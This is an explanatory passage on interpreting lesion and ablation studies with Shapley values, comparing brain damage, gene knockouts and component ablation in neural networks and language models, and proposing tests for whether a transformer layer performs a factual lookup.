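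$$I_{AB} = \phi_{(AB)} - \phi_{A \mid B\ \text{removed}} - \phi_{B \mid A\ \text{removed}} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A negative result means the two parts overlap. For P and A the result is +1/2, so they contribute more together than separately.

However, P may still be only a power supply. A radio with two loudspeakers fits the example, since it needs its power supply and at least one loudspeaker to make a sound. The power supply gets 2/3 of the credit, although the loudspeakers produce the sound. With nine loudspeakers, the power supply would get 9/10 and each loudspeaker 1/90, yet every part would do the same job. The Shapley value measures how much the system's success depends on a part, which partly reflects how many substitutes the part has.

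*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares single lesions with Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over different orders of removal, in a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 random orders.

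Neuron 0 produced the command to do nothing, and its feedback connection to itself held back a disruptive input. Removing only that connection made the player freeze, but removing the whole neuron left nothing to hold back, so the single lesion seemed harmless. Neuron 0's high Shapley value correctly drew the researchers' attention to it, but they had to study its activity and connections to learn what it did. Someone who treated the highest Shapley value as proof of function might have concluded that the command to do nothing was responsible for playing the game.

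The method also works on language models, though it can only produce estimates. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to all 256 experts in Mixtral, with tests on arithmetic, language identification and the capitals of 20 countries. For capitals, the first and last layers contributed most and the middle layers very little. The Shapley value counts contributions to everything the task requires, including processing the question, so this result does not contradict the middle-layer peaks that causal tracing finds in other models.

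One expert in the first layer was important for all three kinds of task (capitals, sums and language identification). Removing it caused a 16 per cent drop in average accuracy, which had been 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. This expert therefore looks more like a general-purpose part than a store of capitals.

Researchers cannot choose which combinations of areas are damaged in patients, so they train an algorithm to predict the results for the missing combinations. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tests this on the lesions that Mah and colleagues used, again with invented deficits. When one area was responsible for a function, and damage either abolished the function or left it intact, the Shapley method identified the area perfectly. When performance depended on the product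 of the surviving amounts of two areas, the method found both but also flagged 48 per cent of the uninvolved areas, though mostly with small scores.

### What carries over to language models

The three fields differ in how well researchers can control and inspect what they damage:

| | Brain damage in patients | Gene knockouts | Ablation in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intervention | No, since injuries cross the borders between areas | Mostly, though a deletion can remove a second gene | Yes, but researchers must choose a replacement value |
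| Identical copies | No | Close relatives, or nearly identical strains | Yes |
| Undoing the damage | No | Partly, through rescue experiments | Yes |
| Known wiring | Roughly | Partly | Completely, if the weights are available |
| Parts shaped for separate jobs | To some extent | Often, but with duplicates and many shared effects | Uncertain, since training adjusts all the parts together |

Experiments on language models avoid several problems with lesion studies. Researchers can ablate one layer without damaging its neighbours, whereas a stroke often damages neighbouring regions supplied by the same artery, which can shift the apparent site of a function. They can also compare the damaged model with an exact copy of the original, so they don't have to assume that different individuals have the same design unless they extend the result to another model. The weights also stay fixed during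 the experiment, which rules out relearning and second mutations.

The logical problems of lesion studies also apply to language models. A layer can be necessary only because it keeps the rest of the model working, as a power supply does in a machine. Backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they replace, and undamaged layers behave differently because their inputs have changed. A component can also seem specific to one task because researchers tested only a few others. Chance results may be an even greater problem than in neuropsychology, because researchers can test thousands of components on thousands of prompts and report the most striking results. Interventions on language models also have problems that patients' lesions do not, such as misleading replacement values and edits that work through pathways the intact model does not use.

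The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether there is anything to locate. The hippocampus has an unusual structure, which is some reason to expect it to have its own function. The MLP layers of a typical transformer all have the same structure before training, so their design gives no reason to expect this, and any differences in function have to come from training.

Training methods can affect how concentrated a function becomes. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, some with a penalty for large weights. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the networks trained with the penalty, but only to 50 per cent in those trained without it. In a similar experiment with 100 neurons, the most important neurons under one kind of penalty each contributed to recognizing several digits. A function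 can therefore be concentrated in a few parts that also serve other functions.

The great advantage of language models is that researchers can test what a part does as well as whether the model needs it. Young and colleagues wanted lesion researchers to define functions precisely and to know how the parts connect, and the second requirement is already met in models with public weights. Take the claim that layer 17 of some model looks up the cities of landmarks. It leads to at least four predictions:

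1. Before layer 17, a probe can identify the landmark but cannot read its city. After layer 17 it can read the city, even for landmarks that were not in its training examples.
2. Removing only the information about the city from the layer's output makes the model fail questions about where the Space Needle is, in many wordings, but not questions about when it opened.
3. Replacing that information with the information for Rome makes the model answer "Rome".
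4. The same interventions on the outputs of other MLP layers do not work as well, even when researchers adapt them to each layer with equal care.

A layer that only combined "Space" and "Needle" into one name would fail the first test, and so would a layer that every answer depended on. Removing the latter would also impair far more than the model's recall of a city. Guo and colleagues used something close to the first test to find their lookup layers for athletes' sports.

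Passing all four tests would be good evidence that layer 17 performs the lookup for the landmarks and wordings tested. It would not rule out a second layer that does the same job when layer 17 is missing, so researchers would also have to ablate layer 17 together with likely backups, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. If layer 17 failed the tests, the lookup might be spread over several layers, and researchers would next repeat the tests on groups of layers.
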